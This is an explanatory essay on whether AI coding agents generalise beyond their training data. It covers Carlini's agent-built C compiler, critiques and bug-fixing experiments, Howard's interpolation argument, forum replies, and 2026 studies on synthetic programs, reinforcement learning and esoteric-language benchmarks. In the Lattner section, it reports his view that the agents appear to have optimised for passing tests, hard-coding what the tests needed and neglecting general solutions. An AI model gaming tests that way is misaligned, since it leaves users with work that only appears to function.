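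Carlini asked for a C compiler, written from scratch in Rust, that could build the Linux kernel. He specified parts of the design but did not explain how to build any of it. For instance, the intermediate representation had to assign each variable only once, a common design that makes programs easier to optimise. The agents had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library.

Each agent ran in an endless loop of sessions. Each session began with no memory of the previous one, so the agent first read the notes left by earlier sessions. It claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the other agents' changes and deleted the file. No agent directed the others. Carlini reports that they usually took the "next most obvious" problem. He gave a few of them special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

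Most of his own effort went into tests and other feedback. As long as there were many separate failing tests, each agent could work on a different one. This stopped working with the kernel, a single enormous program. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established open-source C compiler, as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its share correctly. If it failed, the script moved some of the files in that share back to GCC and tried again. With one miscompiled file among 1,000, halving the number of possible files each time would find it in about ten builds. Since each agent had a different random share, the agents could now look for different bugs.

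The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as large programs such as the SQLite database, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. Anthropic's own description of the project, *Claude's C Compiler*, lists over 150 other programs that a later version could build. According to that description, people wrote tests and guided some of the process but gave no interactive help with debugging.

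Even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with every optimisation switched off. Towards the end of development, new features and bug fixes often broke something that had worked. Carlini says he tried hard to fix several of these weaknesses but did not fully succeed.

The hardest problem was compiling the small part of the Linux kernel that runs in 16-bit mode, an old mode in which x86 PCs can start. Linux limits this code to 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler could generate correct 16-bit code, but it took up more than 60 kilobytes. The agents never got it small enough, so the compiler called GCC for that step.

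This failure does not fit the idea that models fail where their training data runs out, because GCC can do the job and its source code is public. The likelier cause is the general inefficiency of Claude's compiler. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) compared the two on a function that adds two numbers. GCC at full optimisation used one instruction for the sum and one to return. Claude's compiler first copied both numbers from the processor's fast registers to memory, then loaded them back to add them. Overhead like this in every function makes a program much larger. Removing it is difficult because many parts of a compiler must work well together, but compiler engineers have written about it for decades.

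### What readers of the code found

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang, studied the project's source code and history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) found that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture, which followed the structure that universities teach. Some names matched LLVM's, including `GetElementPtr`, an instruction for finding the address of an item inside a larger structure, and `Mem2Reg`, a step for moving variables out of memory. He concluded that Claude had "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust, and he saw nothing novel in the result.

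Lattner called language models "distribution followers", meaning that they produce solutions typical of the work they learned from. But he considered the compiler a milestone because the agents had kept a consistent architecture across a whole system, whereas earlier tools had written single functions. He also rejected the complaint that Claude had learned from existing compilers, writing, "I certainly learned from GCC when building Clang!"

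Carlini had called the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. In software, that phrase usually means the developers have never seen the code they are replacing. Claude had almost certainly seen it in training. Lattner notes that some readers found standard headers and utility code that strongly resembled existing versions.

Lattner found the compiler's mistakes more revealing than its design, because several suggested that the agents had worked towards passing the tests and neglected general solutions. Part of the optimiser read back the assembly text the compiler had just generated, when it should have worked on an intermediate representation. The compiler also appeared to use hard-coded replacements for whatever its tests needed instead of reading the system's header files, which declare standard functions such as `printf`. He considered this the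 biggest problem and predicted that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its tests.

The point about headers is doubtful. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* had already compared the two compilers' output after they expanded the headers in a short program. Claude's compiler produced 3,361 lines and GCC produced 855, and the extra lines were blank space and line markers from the headers. Anthropic also says that users must have the system headers installed. The compiler may have hard-coded some declarations, but it evidently read at least some headers.

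The same comparison with GCC includes a small test of the prediction on programs that the agents had not worked with. Its author wrote new programs to check the layout of data in memory, calls through function pointers, and the rules for infinity and "not a number" in floating-point arithmetic, among other things. The programs gave the same results with both compilers, down to the last decimal place. In one case Claude's compiler left a message in the finished file that the program could never display, which wastes space but doesn't affect the output. These were all textbook uses of C, however, so the results are weak evidence about unusual programs.

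### A compiler that accepts wrong programs

*Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, a post on the blog The Shape of Code, is by someone who had written several industrial compilers and a sentence-by-sentence commentary on the C standard. The code was so well organised that he at first suspected Claude had stitched it together from existing compilers. He searched for a selection of its comments elsewhere and found no matches. This is evidence that Claude did not copy those comments verbatim, but the search would miss code that Claude had translated from C or C++. To test unusual cases, he then tried examples from his commentary, and the compiler handled rarely used features such as complex numbers and obscure rules about where a name is valid.

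It did badly at rejecting programs that break the rules. This fragment, for example, multiplies two points, which C does not allow:

```c
struct point { int x, y; } p, q;
int n = p * q;
```

A C compiler should report an error here. Claude's compiler failed to catch many errors of this kind, including arithmetic on such structures and two conflicting declarations of the same name. The blogger attributes this to models training on source code that compiles, which contains no such errors.

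His explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The training data must also have included the source code of compilers that make these checks, along with many questions from programmers about the resulting error messages. A simpler explanation is that Carlini judged the compiler by whether it could build working programs, and a compiler that accepts everything passes such a test as easily as one that checks carefully. The blogger mentions a free collection of tests for the 80 parts of the C standard that state such rules. If agents with those tests quickly added the missing checks, the main cause would be what Carlini had tested. If they kept failing, the training data would be a more likely cause.

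He found a similar gap in the optimiser. The source contained code for an optimisation that avoids computing the same expression twice, but in a few trials the compiler didn't perform it. Pretraining on finished compilers would teach a model that compilers include such code. Tests that check only a program's output would not reveal that the code does nothing.

### Eleven repairs

The best test of Lattner's prediction came from John Regehr, a computer scientist whose research group builds tools that use random programs to find compiler bugs. Two of these tools, Csmith and YARPGen, generate valid C programs that no person would write. A tester compiles each program, runs it, and compares its output with that of the same program built by another compiler, or with a result YARPGen computed in advance. Someone had already reported on the project's page that Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of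 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs without reporting an error.

Regehr (2026) wanted to know how extensive the compiler's bugs were. Whenever YARPGen found a failure, he used another tool to shrink the program to a few lines, then gave the shortened program to OpenAI's Codex with no help except access to GCC and LLVM for comparison. After 11 repairs, he let each tool run overnight.

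| Random programs from | Wrong results before the repairs | Wrong results after 11 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Csmith | 14 of 101 | 0 of about 200,000 |
| YARPGen | 5 of 101 | 0 of about 200,000 |

When a test finds no failures in n random trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For each tool, that bound is about one program in 67,000, and it applies only to the part of C that the tool generates. The Csmith result is especially informative because Regehr had used only YARPGen to find the bugs.

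Most of the bugs concerned the rules for converting between number types. One failing program divided 3,357,492,005 by 3. A 32-bit number can be that large only if the program declares it unsigned (never negative), because signed 32-bit numbers stop at 2,147,483,647. One repair corrected a division shortcut that assumed every unsigned 32-bit number would fit in the signed range.

Regehr points out that this outcome was far from certain, because the agents could have produced a compiler so specialised for its tests that no small set of repairs would make it handle C in general. Their compiler instead needed 11 corrections to give "a reasonable impression of being correct". This goes against the stronger reading of Lattner's prediction, although the original version failed on random programs much more often than its 99% score on the test suites would suggest. Still, Regehr considered the bugs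 basic, the kind that come from not reading the standard closely, and thought the compiler was of no use to people who work on production compilers.

The random programs were unfamiliar inputs for the compiler, which is an ordinary program, so they did not test Claude on an unfamiliar task. They show that Claude wrote a fairly general compiler, which it could have done by adapting a general design from its training data.

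### Howard's argument

A day after Regehr's post, the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, an interview in which Jeremy Howard used the compiler to support a much broader claim. Howard had created ULMFiT, an early method of training a language model on general text and then fine-tuning it, because he hypothesized that predicting the next word well requires abstractions. To complete a sentence about the US president in 1956, for example, a model needs some representation of presidents, and therefore of leaders and of groups that have them. He does not argue in the interview that models merely store text, and he accepts that combining remembered things in interesting ways is a form of creativity that models are good at.

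Howard's argument begins with the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A curve fitted to a set of points is usually reliable between those points (interpolation) but can go in any direction beyond them (extrapolation). He says language models do the same thing in many more dimensions.

A small example shows what he means. Take five points from the curve y = 1/(1 + x²), at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The polynomial

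y = 1 − 0.6x² + 0.1x⁴

passes through all five. Between −2 and 2 it is never more than 0.17 away from the true curve. At x = 4 the true value is 1/17, and the polynomial gives 17.

The polynomial fails because it has the wrong form. Someone who had worked out the formula 1/(1 + x²) from the same five points would be right everywhere. A model is therefore much less likely to fail outside its training data if it has learned the underlying rule rather than a rough fit. Howard's analogy assumes that code models have learned only rough fits. The planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues are evidence against this assumption as a general claim, because a method that breaks down beyond familiar sizes could hardly have produced GPT-5's longest plans.

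Howard next argues that coding, which he sees as a kind of translation, is interpolation. On this view, the compiler was a "style transfer problem", and Claude rewrote compilers from its training data in the style of Rust. He thinks the lack of internet access made no difference because Lattner's work was in the data many times.

Howard considers designing software that does not resemble earlier software to be extrapolation. He thinks this is most of software engineering, and that models are very bad at it and may always be. He says a model writes about 90% of his new code, but this hasn't made him much more productive because typing was never the slow part. His research often goes beyond what others have done, and several times a day he sees a model go from "incredibly clever" to getting the most basic facts about how the world works wrong. He takes the sudden change as a sign that the conversation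 has moved outside the training data.

### How far the compiler supports him

Howard's best evidence of copying came from Lattner, who had told him that the compiler repeats a choice in LLVM that Lattner now regrets and that no other compiler makes. Howard doesn't say which choice it was. Two engineers may arrive at the same good design independently, but they are much less likely to make the same odd mistake, so the repetition is strong evidence that the model copied from LLVM. The Bulgarian commission rates that Meeus and colleagues found are convincing for the same reason.

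The 11 bugs suggest that Claude did not closely copy GCC or Clang. Regehr could not remember ever finding a bug like them in GCC, and had found perhaps one or two in Clang when that compiler was very young. If Claude had faithfully translated the relevant parts of either compiler, it should have reproduced the correct treatment of numbers. A careless translation could have introduced the bugs, so they don't rule out recombination, but Claude must have written a good deal of the detail without an accurate copy to follow.

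In the interview, the host Tim Scarfe suggested that the tests had worked as a critic, letting the agents search for a solution by trial and error. Howard replied that they didn't need to search because they "literally already know how to pass those tests" from existing software. The project's history makes this hard to accept. Carlini had given earlier models the same task. The first Opus 4 versions could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. GCC and LLVM had been public for many years, so those models had presumably trained on them too. Something other than access to the source code must explain why Opus 4.6 did better. The model may have been more capable, or a better harness may have helped.

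A calculation on The Shape of Code shows how much the feedback mattered. If each of the compiler's 351 source files independently had a 99% chance of being right at the first attempt, the chance that all of them would be right would be 0.99³⁵¹, or 2.9%. The blogger inferred that people must have broken the work down for Claude with detailed prompts, but according to Carlini, the agents divided it up themselves and repaired their errors as tests exposed them. Repairing errors in a 100,000-line system takes more than knowing what other compilers look like, because the errors are specific to that system.

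The evidence therefore supports Howard on where the design came from, but not his claim that Claude only translated known software. It has almost no bearing on his claim about new designs, because nobody asked Claude for one. Carlini wanted a compiler compatible with GCC and specified a standard intermediate representation, so a conventional architecture was the right response. Lattner says he sees nothing novel in it, but the request gave Claude no reason to be original. He adds that invention is harder to train and test for, since "there is no test suite for an idea that does not exist".

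### Replies on LessWrong

Several people replied to the interview on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion about AI risk takes place. Some agreed with Howard. One described models going round in loops or falling back on standard views when asked about questions that nobody has thought through clearly. Others accepted that he had noticed something real but objected to his explanation.

One objection concerns the word "extrapolation". In a space with many dimensions, nearly every new input is extrapolation in the strict sense. An input counts as interpolation if it is a weighted average of training examples, with no negative weights, so each of its coordinates must lie between the smallest and largest values in the data. For n examples and d independent coordinates, the chance that a new input meets even this weaker requirement is

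((n − 1) / (n + 1))^d.

If coordinates are independent, the chance that a new point falls within the range of 1,000 training examples on every coordinate is 99.8% with one coordinate, about 14% with 1,000, and around two in a billion with 10,000. Real data is less extreme because its coordinates depend on one another, but code models work with thousands of numbers for each token. If falling outside this range caused failure, they would fail almost all the time. Howard needs a different measure of distance from the training data that reflects which differences matter.

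The same commenter also thought extrapolation was a poor description of human achievement. In the commenter's view, people invented language, science and microchips without new training data from outside. They reached the moon by building each advance on earlier ones, and nothing known in 30,000 BC contained a trend that anyone could have extended to a moon landing.

A related reply is that people also recombine existing ideas, and do badly when they have nothing familiar to work with. The writer imagines an invention that depends on five ideas. When only three exist, someone has to recognise that they belong together and come up with the other two. Once all five exist, they only need to be combined, and several groups may do so at almost the same time. This would explain why independent teams so often solve an old problem within months of each other. Lattner's remark about learning from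 GCC supports the same reply, because if an engineer can learn from GCC and go on to design something better, dependence on earlier work cannot be what separates people from models.

This weakens any argument that recombination is inferior in itself, but it doesn't make models equal to people. The same commenter thought that the models of the time knew far more ideas than any person but were worse at combining them, and even worse at inventing a missing one. The most impressive human examples take months of work, during which people keep learning, while a model has only its notes and whatever fits into its current session. On this view, the gap is one of degree and might close. AI-assisted discoveries in mathematics and cryptography later in 2026 bear on whether it has.

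Another participant suggested that missing context was a better guide to when models seem brilliant or stupid. They considered Claude smarter than themselves in every way when it had all the relevant information, though it never quite did. The more fully they explained the exact problem, the approaches they had tried and why those had failed, the closer Claude came to matching or exceeding them. A model serves many users who want different things, and its only evidence about each user is what they write. Even an empty answer may be a reasonable response to a different user, because some would be satisfied with confident-sounding vagueness and the model has no evidence that this one is an expert.

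The compiler fits this account well. C has a written standard and large test collections, and GCC can be used to check what any particular program should do. Few requests come with such a complete description of what the user wants, and Carlini worked to make this information easy for the agents to use. The result was poor where he supplied no tests, as with programs that a compiler should reject. Karpathy's unusual training code had no such reference.

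But the account may give models too much credit. Another participant remarked that finding the right context is often a large part of solving a problem. If a person must first work out which facts matter and which approaches lead nowhere, the result partly reflects that person's ability. The commenter who proposed the account largely agreed, having found that Claude was bad at gathering context and usually ended up on an irrelevant track when left to make all the decisions. Experiments that remove information from a task and then restore it can test the idea more directly than such reports.

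The same commenter also made the most serious objection to Howard's argument. If models can combine features that never occurred together in training, then "inside the training distribution" has to include everything people have written and anything that could be made by recombining it, however abstractly. It is then hard to say what falls outside the distribution, so saying that a model failed because a task was outside it explains the failure only if the critic could have predicted it.

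Howard is open to this objection because he says that there are so many ways to interpolate within the training data that "we don't really know yet what the limitations of that is". He can therefore call it interpolation when a model solves a hard problem and extrapolation when it fails. Karpathy is less open to the objection because he describes a kind of mistake that anyone can check for. If he is right, models should restore a common convention when a program departs from it.

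Several participants tried to make the dispute testable. One argued that small departures from familiar material would be easier to study than the revolutionary inventions people usually give as examples. They cited work in which Melanie Mitchell and collaborators altered the alphabet in letter puzzles and found weaknesses in language models. Wu and colleagues had done much the same with the numbering of lists. Another participant predicted that the current Claude would cope with a new board game made from parts of chess, go and other classics, but would have more trouble with something like the video game Baba Is You, in which the rules are words on the board and the player changes them by pushing the words around.

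One person had already built a private test of this sort. A model received tools that changed a pattern of zeros and ones in unknown ways, experimented with them for a limited number of steps, and then had to turn one pattern into another. Nearly all the differences in performance came from the program around the model rather than the choice of model. This is an informal report about a toy task, but it fits Carlini's experience that most of his work went into the environment he built for the agents.

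## March to June 2026: programs unlike the training data

Howard claims that models fail abruptly when a task lies outside their training data. Checking this requires knowing what the data contains and how far a given task is from it. For most large models, nobody outside the company can find out. Some researchers therefore train small models on data they have made themselves, while others test large models in programming languages that hardly anyone uses. These languages differ from Python far more than the altered versions of Python from 2023 did.

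### Seven million small programs

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, used a language small enough to list every program in it. Each program takes a number x and returns a number. It can use x any number of times and up to six operations in all, chosen from the four arithmetic operations, sine, cosine, exponentials, logarithms and square roots. About 7 million programs remained after the researchers dropped those that seldom gave a valid number.

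They gave models the programming-by-example task that Li and Ellis had studied, with 1,000 input-output pairs for each program. A model's answer counted as correct if it produced the right output for all 1,000 inputs, even if it looked nothing like the original program.

Voigt and colleagues measure the distance between programs in two ways. One compares behaviour. They run each program on the same evenly spaced inputs and standardise its outputs, y:

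z = (y − mean of y) / (standard deviation of y).

They then compress the results to 32 numbers per program and measure the straight-line distance between programs. Standardising removes differences of scale, so only the shape of the curve affects the distance. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the program x gives 1, 2, 3 and the program x + x gives 2, 4, 6. Both standardise to −1.22, 0, 1.22, so their distance is zero. The program x × x gives 1, 4, 9, which standardises to −1.11, −0.20, 1.31. Before compression, it is about 0.25 from the other two.

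The second measure compares structure. The researchers represent each program as a tree that shows what each operation applies to, break the tree into small overlapping pieces, and compare the pieces from two programs. For example, x × (x + x) and x × x + x × x always give the same result, so their behavioural distance is zero, but their trees differ.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained one model on a million programs that varied widely in structure, another on a million that varied in behaviour, and a third on a million that varied in both. They tested each model on 1,000 unseen programs of each kind. The table shows how often a single attempt was correct.

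| Training programs varied in | Tested on varied structures | Tested on varied behaviours | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 18.4% | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| Behaviour | 10.6% | 30.5% | 9.9% |
| Both | 19.5% | 18.9% | 19.3% |

The model trained on varied behaviours got the highest score in the table on its own kind of test, but its score fell by about two thirds on the other kinds. The model trained on both did about equally well on every kind. On varied structures, it did slightly better than the model trained on them alone. All three models trained on the same number of examples, so the differences come from which programs the researchers chose.

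In the second experiment, they trained a model on programs from the 80% nearest the centre of the space and tested it on new problems from both that region and the outer 20%. When they defined the regions by behaviour, the model solved 13.1% of problems both inside and outside the training region. When they defined them by structure, it solved 18.8% inside and 13.0% outside. The paper describes this as a drop of over 30%, which is relative to the starting score; the absolute drop is 5.8 percentage points.

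The behavioural result is evidence against recall, because no training program behaved like the ones in the outer region. The model must have combined familiar operations to produce behaviour it had never seen, which is consistent with both the recombination and general ability accounts. The drop in performance on new structures fits recombination better, although it is only partial and far from the abrupt failure that Howard describes.

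The score may also have fallen because programs with unusual structures are harder to work out from examples. Voigt and colleagues could check this by training a second model on the outer region and seeing whether it scored 18.8% there. The 13.0% may overstate how often the model produced new structures, because a program with an unusual structure can have an equivalent with an ordinary one, and a model that writes the ordinary version still passes.

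Voigt and colleagues also tested models on programs of a different kind from those in the training set. The problems the models solved were, on average, closer to a training program than the problems they failed, so the researchers describe generalisation as "fuzzy behavioral retrieval". They suggest that apparent reasoning on public coding tests is often interpolation too, because large models have so much training data that almost any problem is close to some of it.

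That is a large extrapolation from models with at most eight layers, which wrote each answer in one go and could not reason in text or run their programs. Larger models did better in every condition, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power, and the gap between familiar and new structures did not close.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds procedures

Voigt and colleagues trained their models only to imitate programs, but coding agents also go through reinforcement learning on tests. Reinforcement learning might teach a model new procedures, or just make it choose more reliably among solutions it could already write.

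Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with pass@k, the measure of success within k attempts that OpenAI had used for Codex. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each of them in 5% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the original model had a 99.9% chance of solving each problem (1 − 0.95¹²⁸), while the trained model would solve only the first. Its average pass@128 has fallen from 99.9% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, even though it can solve fewer problems.

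Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. One code model was trained with reinforcement learning on 12,000 programming problems, and they tested it on recent contest problems and extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better at small k, but their base models overtook them on all the benchmarks as k grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its reinforcement-learning version at k = 128.

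The original models also assigned fairly high probability to the solutions the trained models wrote. The researchers conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely but does not add new ones. By contrast, models trained on a stronger model's answers could solve problems they could not solve before.

Training can greatly change what a model does in practice by making existing steps more likely, even if it teaches the model no new kind of step. Suppose a program requires 40 decisions and a model gets each one right with probability 0.7. It will write a correct program about once in 1.6 million attempts. If training raises the probability to 0.98, the model will succeed in about 45% of attempts.

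In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced a jump of this size. They built DELTA, a collection of programming problems generated from templates. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured marks on a tape. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories and designed new puzzles, so a model could not have seen the solutions before. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

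A small open model, Qwen3-4B, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help, because it compares successful attempts with failures and there were no successes. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. Performance improved a little and then stalled, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%, including on puzzles the model had not practised.

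This refutes any general claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model past what it could do in a hundred or so attempts. It is weaker evidence that the model learned a new idea. As the 40-decision example shows, a model can fail 128 times even if it can do every step required. The underlying method, keeping track of how much of the sequence the factory has found so far, is also well known in computer science. Qwen may already have been able to use that method and learned how to express it in the new language.

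Sun and colleagues tested how far learned skills carry over, using programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a moving container. Training on one set of problems helped models solve harder versions of them, as well as problems that combined skills the models had practised separately, such as handling a rotating object and a rotating container. The models still failed when a problem called for a different approach, for example when special starting conditions make the object repeat the same path. These results are close to what the recombination account predicts.

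*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), a reply to Yue and colleagues, agrees with Sun and colleagues. It argues that reinforcement learning can incentivize reasoning capacity when models train with a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier problems. Sun and colleagues think both outcomes are possible, depending on the rewards, the difficulty of the tasks and the mix of data. It is unclear which outcome is more common in companies' coding agents, because the companies publish too little about how they train them.

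### Five languages that hardly anyone uses

The entry *Esoteric programming language* on a wiki for enthusiasts explains that people design such languages to try out strange ideas, "to be hard to program in", or as a joke. In March 2026, Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra of the research group Lossfunk used five of them for a test called *EsoLang-Bench*. It has 80 exercises, such as adding two numbers, sorting a list or finding a greatest common divisor, and a model has to solve each one in every language:

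- Brainfuck has only eight instructions, each a single symbol.
- Befunge-98 programs are grids of symbols that the computer can follow in four directions.
- Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has functions but no variables.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, and the characters' lines do the calculations.

This Brainfuck program reads two digits and prints their sum:

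```
,>,
<[->+<]
++++++[->--------<]
>.
```

Brainfuck's memory is a row of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255, and the program works on one cell at a time. The first line reads a character into the first cell, moves right and reads another into the second. The brackets in the second line form a loop that subtracts 1 from the first cell and adds 1 to the second until the first reaches 0. Computers store the characters "0" to "9" as the numbers 48 to 57, so the total is 48 too high. The third line corrects this by subtracting 8 six times, and the last line prints the result.

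With the input 23, the second cell goes from 51 to 101 to 53, which prints as "5". With the input 58, the cell ends at 61 and the program prints "=" instead of 13. A program that also handles longer numbers and minus signs needs thousands of symbols, and the cells have no names to remind the programmer what they contain.

Models that scored 85 to 95% on standard tests such as HumanEval scored 0 to 11% on these languages. GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving 9 of 80 problems in Befunge-98, and no model solved any problem beyond the easiest of four difficulty levels. Showing the models three solved examples beforehand made no significant difference.

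The recall account predicts a steep fall in scores like this one when difficulty stays the same, but here difficulty rises too. Many professional programmers would also score close to zero in Brainfuck if they couldn't test their programs, and that wouldn't show that they had memorised their Python. Sharma and Chopra report no scores for people. One of them solved most of the problems using the same documentation as the models, which shows that the problems are solvable, but they could test and revise the programs freely. A less popular ordinary language, or a newly invented one that is easy to use, would separate unfamiliarity from difficulty much better.

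The headline comparison was also weak because the 85 to 95% came from different problems. Sharma and Chopra later gave models the same 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, and the best models solved all of them. The problems are therefore easy for these models, and the difficulty comes from the rare languages. It is not yet known whether the cause is the languages' rarity or their design.

The wording of *EsoLang-Bench* became more cautious over the spring. In March, its web page said that the results expose how code generation "relies on training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". By May, *EsoLang-Bench* described the test as measuring how well models carry their problem-solving over to languages outside their training distribution. It called the gap consistent with a lack of training data and said that proving the cause would take a controlled experiment, such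 as one with an invented language. The later wording fits the evidence, because a model could have learned a very general way of solving problems in Python and still be unable to express the solutions in Brainfuck.

### Agents that write programs to write programs

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the problems to coding agents. They left out Unlambda because it ran too slowly. An agent worked through all 80 problems in one language in a single session. It had a short reference guide, could keep files from one problem to the next, and could run its programs any number of times. It had three attempts per problem to submit a solution to six tests, and could not see their inputs or expected answers.

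| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Whitespace, of 80 | Shakespeare, of 80 | Befunge-98, of 80 | Brainfuck, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 78.2% | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |

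GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems. Three months earlier, the best models had scored 11% or less on the first version of the test. The agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified differ by at most 7 points, while their scores on this test range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Flawed problems and recall compress the scores on Verified, but agents that are equally good at repairing well-known Python projects can also be very unequal in a language they have rarely seen.

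In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly avoided writing the language. They wrote Python programs that produced it, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. Nothing in the instructions suggested this. A very simple version of such a program might contain this function:

```python
def add_into(source, target):
    right = ">" * (target - source)
    left = "<" * (target - source)
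    return "[-" + right + "+" + left + "]"
```

For cells 0 and 1 it returns `[->+<]`, the loop from the earlier example. For cells 0 and 40 it writes 40 arrows in each direction, which a person or a model might easily miscount. The agents built libraries of functions like this to copy numbers, compare them, do arithmetic digit by digit and print the result. They could solve later problems by combining functions they had already tested.

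Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. Sharma and colleagues give two accounts of the fourth problem, which was to add two whole numbers. In one, Opus submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 symbols, which failed, and then wrote a program to generate the Brainfuck. The generator's 24,500-symbol output passed. In the other, from a session with looser rules, Opus immediately chose to write a generator. The first version could not handle large or negative numbers, so Opus rewrote the generator instead of patching the Brainfuck.

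To find out how much the strategy mattered, the researchers banned it for the two strongest agents. They also tried requiring generators to be written in languages other than Python. The table shows how many Brainfuck problems the agents solved.

| How the agent had to write Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 27 | 29 |
| With a Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| With a JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
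| With a Rust generator | 55 | 79 |

Scores in Befunge-98 also fell sharply when the researchers banned generators. The ban probably accounts for most of the drop, but the researchers enforced it by taking away the agents' command line, which agents also use to check their work in other ways.

Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 did much better than in the original test. As an agent writing Brainfuck directly, it solved 29 problems. In the original test it had solved at most 5, although it could revise each program up to five times after seeing which tests had failed. The low March scores therefore underestimated how well the model could program directly in the unfamiliar language when it could experiment.

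### What weaker agents were missing

Sharma and colleagues then tried to teach the strategy to three weaker agents. In one version, they gave the agents written advice on how to build a generator, store numbers as digits and test the results. In the other, they added a small library of working code, taken mainly from Opus's sessions, which contained no solutions to the problems.

| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | With advice | With advice and code | Befunge-98: no help | With advice | With advice and code |
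|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |

The missing context account predicts that a good explanation should repair many failures, and here it repaired almost none. The recombination account predicts that help works if it supplies the missing part, which fits the results for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini. But that part had to be made first, and Opus had made most of it during its own sessions. The strongest agents could build the part themselves, the middling ones could use it only when it was supplied, and Haiku could do neither.

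The Brainfuck library already contained the digit-by-digit arithmetic, so the agents that received it had some of the hardest code written for them. This doesn't explain the gain in Befunge-98, where the only code in the library was a simulator for running programs. The agents could already run Befunge programs, so it is unclear why the simulator helped GPT-5.4 mini so much. Perhaps the model understood the language's rules better when it could read them as Python.

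More trial and error did not make up for a poor strategy. When the researchers varied how many times agents could run their programs, Opus improved with more runs in both languages, while Haiku stayed near the bottom at every limit. Opus also needed fewer tokens than Sonnet to solve the first 20 problems in each language.

### Planning, or a way back to Python

Writing a generator is partly a way to avoid working in an unfamiliar language. It turns a Brainfuck problem into a problem in Python, which models write best, and leaves only a few short patterns to write in Brainfuck. The idea is not new, since programmers have published compilers that output Brainfuck, and Opus 4.6 also wrote Carlini's C compiler. When Sharma and colleagues stopped agents from writing generators, the two strongest agents failed on most of the problems.

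It is also planning in the behavioural sense, since the agents changed their method and still reached the goal. In the session with looser rules, Opus also produced a written plan. It wrote that it would create a generator "to handle this and future problems", then reused and extended the library for the rest of the session. The later work matched the plan, but that doesn't prove the plan guided it. Nobody has looked for latent planning here, and outside researchers can't examine these models' activations.

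The problem in that session was to decide whether one string is a rotation of another, as "cdab" is of "abcd". Opus began with the textbook method, which is to write the first string twice and search for the second inside it. It then chose to try each rotation in turn instead, because searching is difficult in Brainfuck. This change is hard to explain by recall, since a model that tended to reproduce stored solutions should have kept the textbook method. However, the researchers selected this excerpt to illustrate such adaptations, so it doesn't show how often agents make them.

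Planning and dependence on training data are therefore compatible in this case. The agents found a way to reach the goal using what they already knew. This was difficult, since the weaker agents also knew Python and still failed after reading a description of the method. The result counts against Howard's view that there is little point in continuing once a task becomes unfamiliar. It counts less against his narrower claim about new designs, because every exercise had a standard solution and only the language was unusual.

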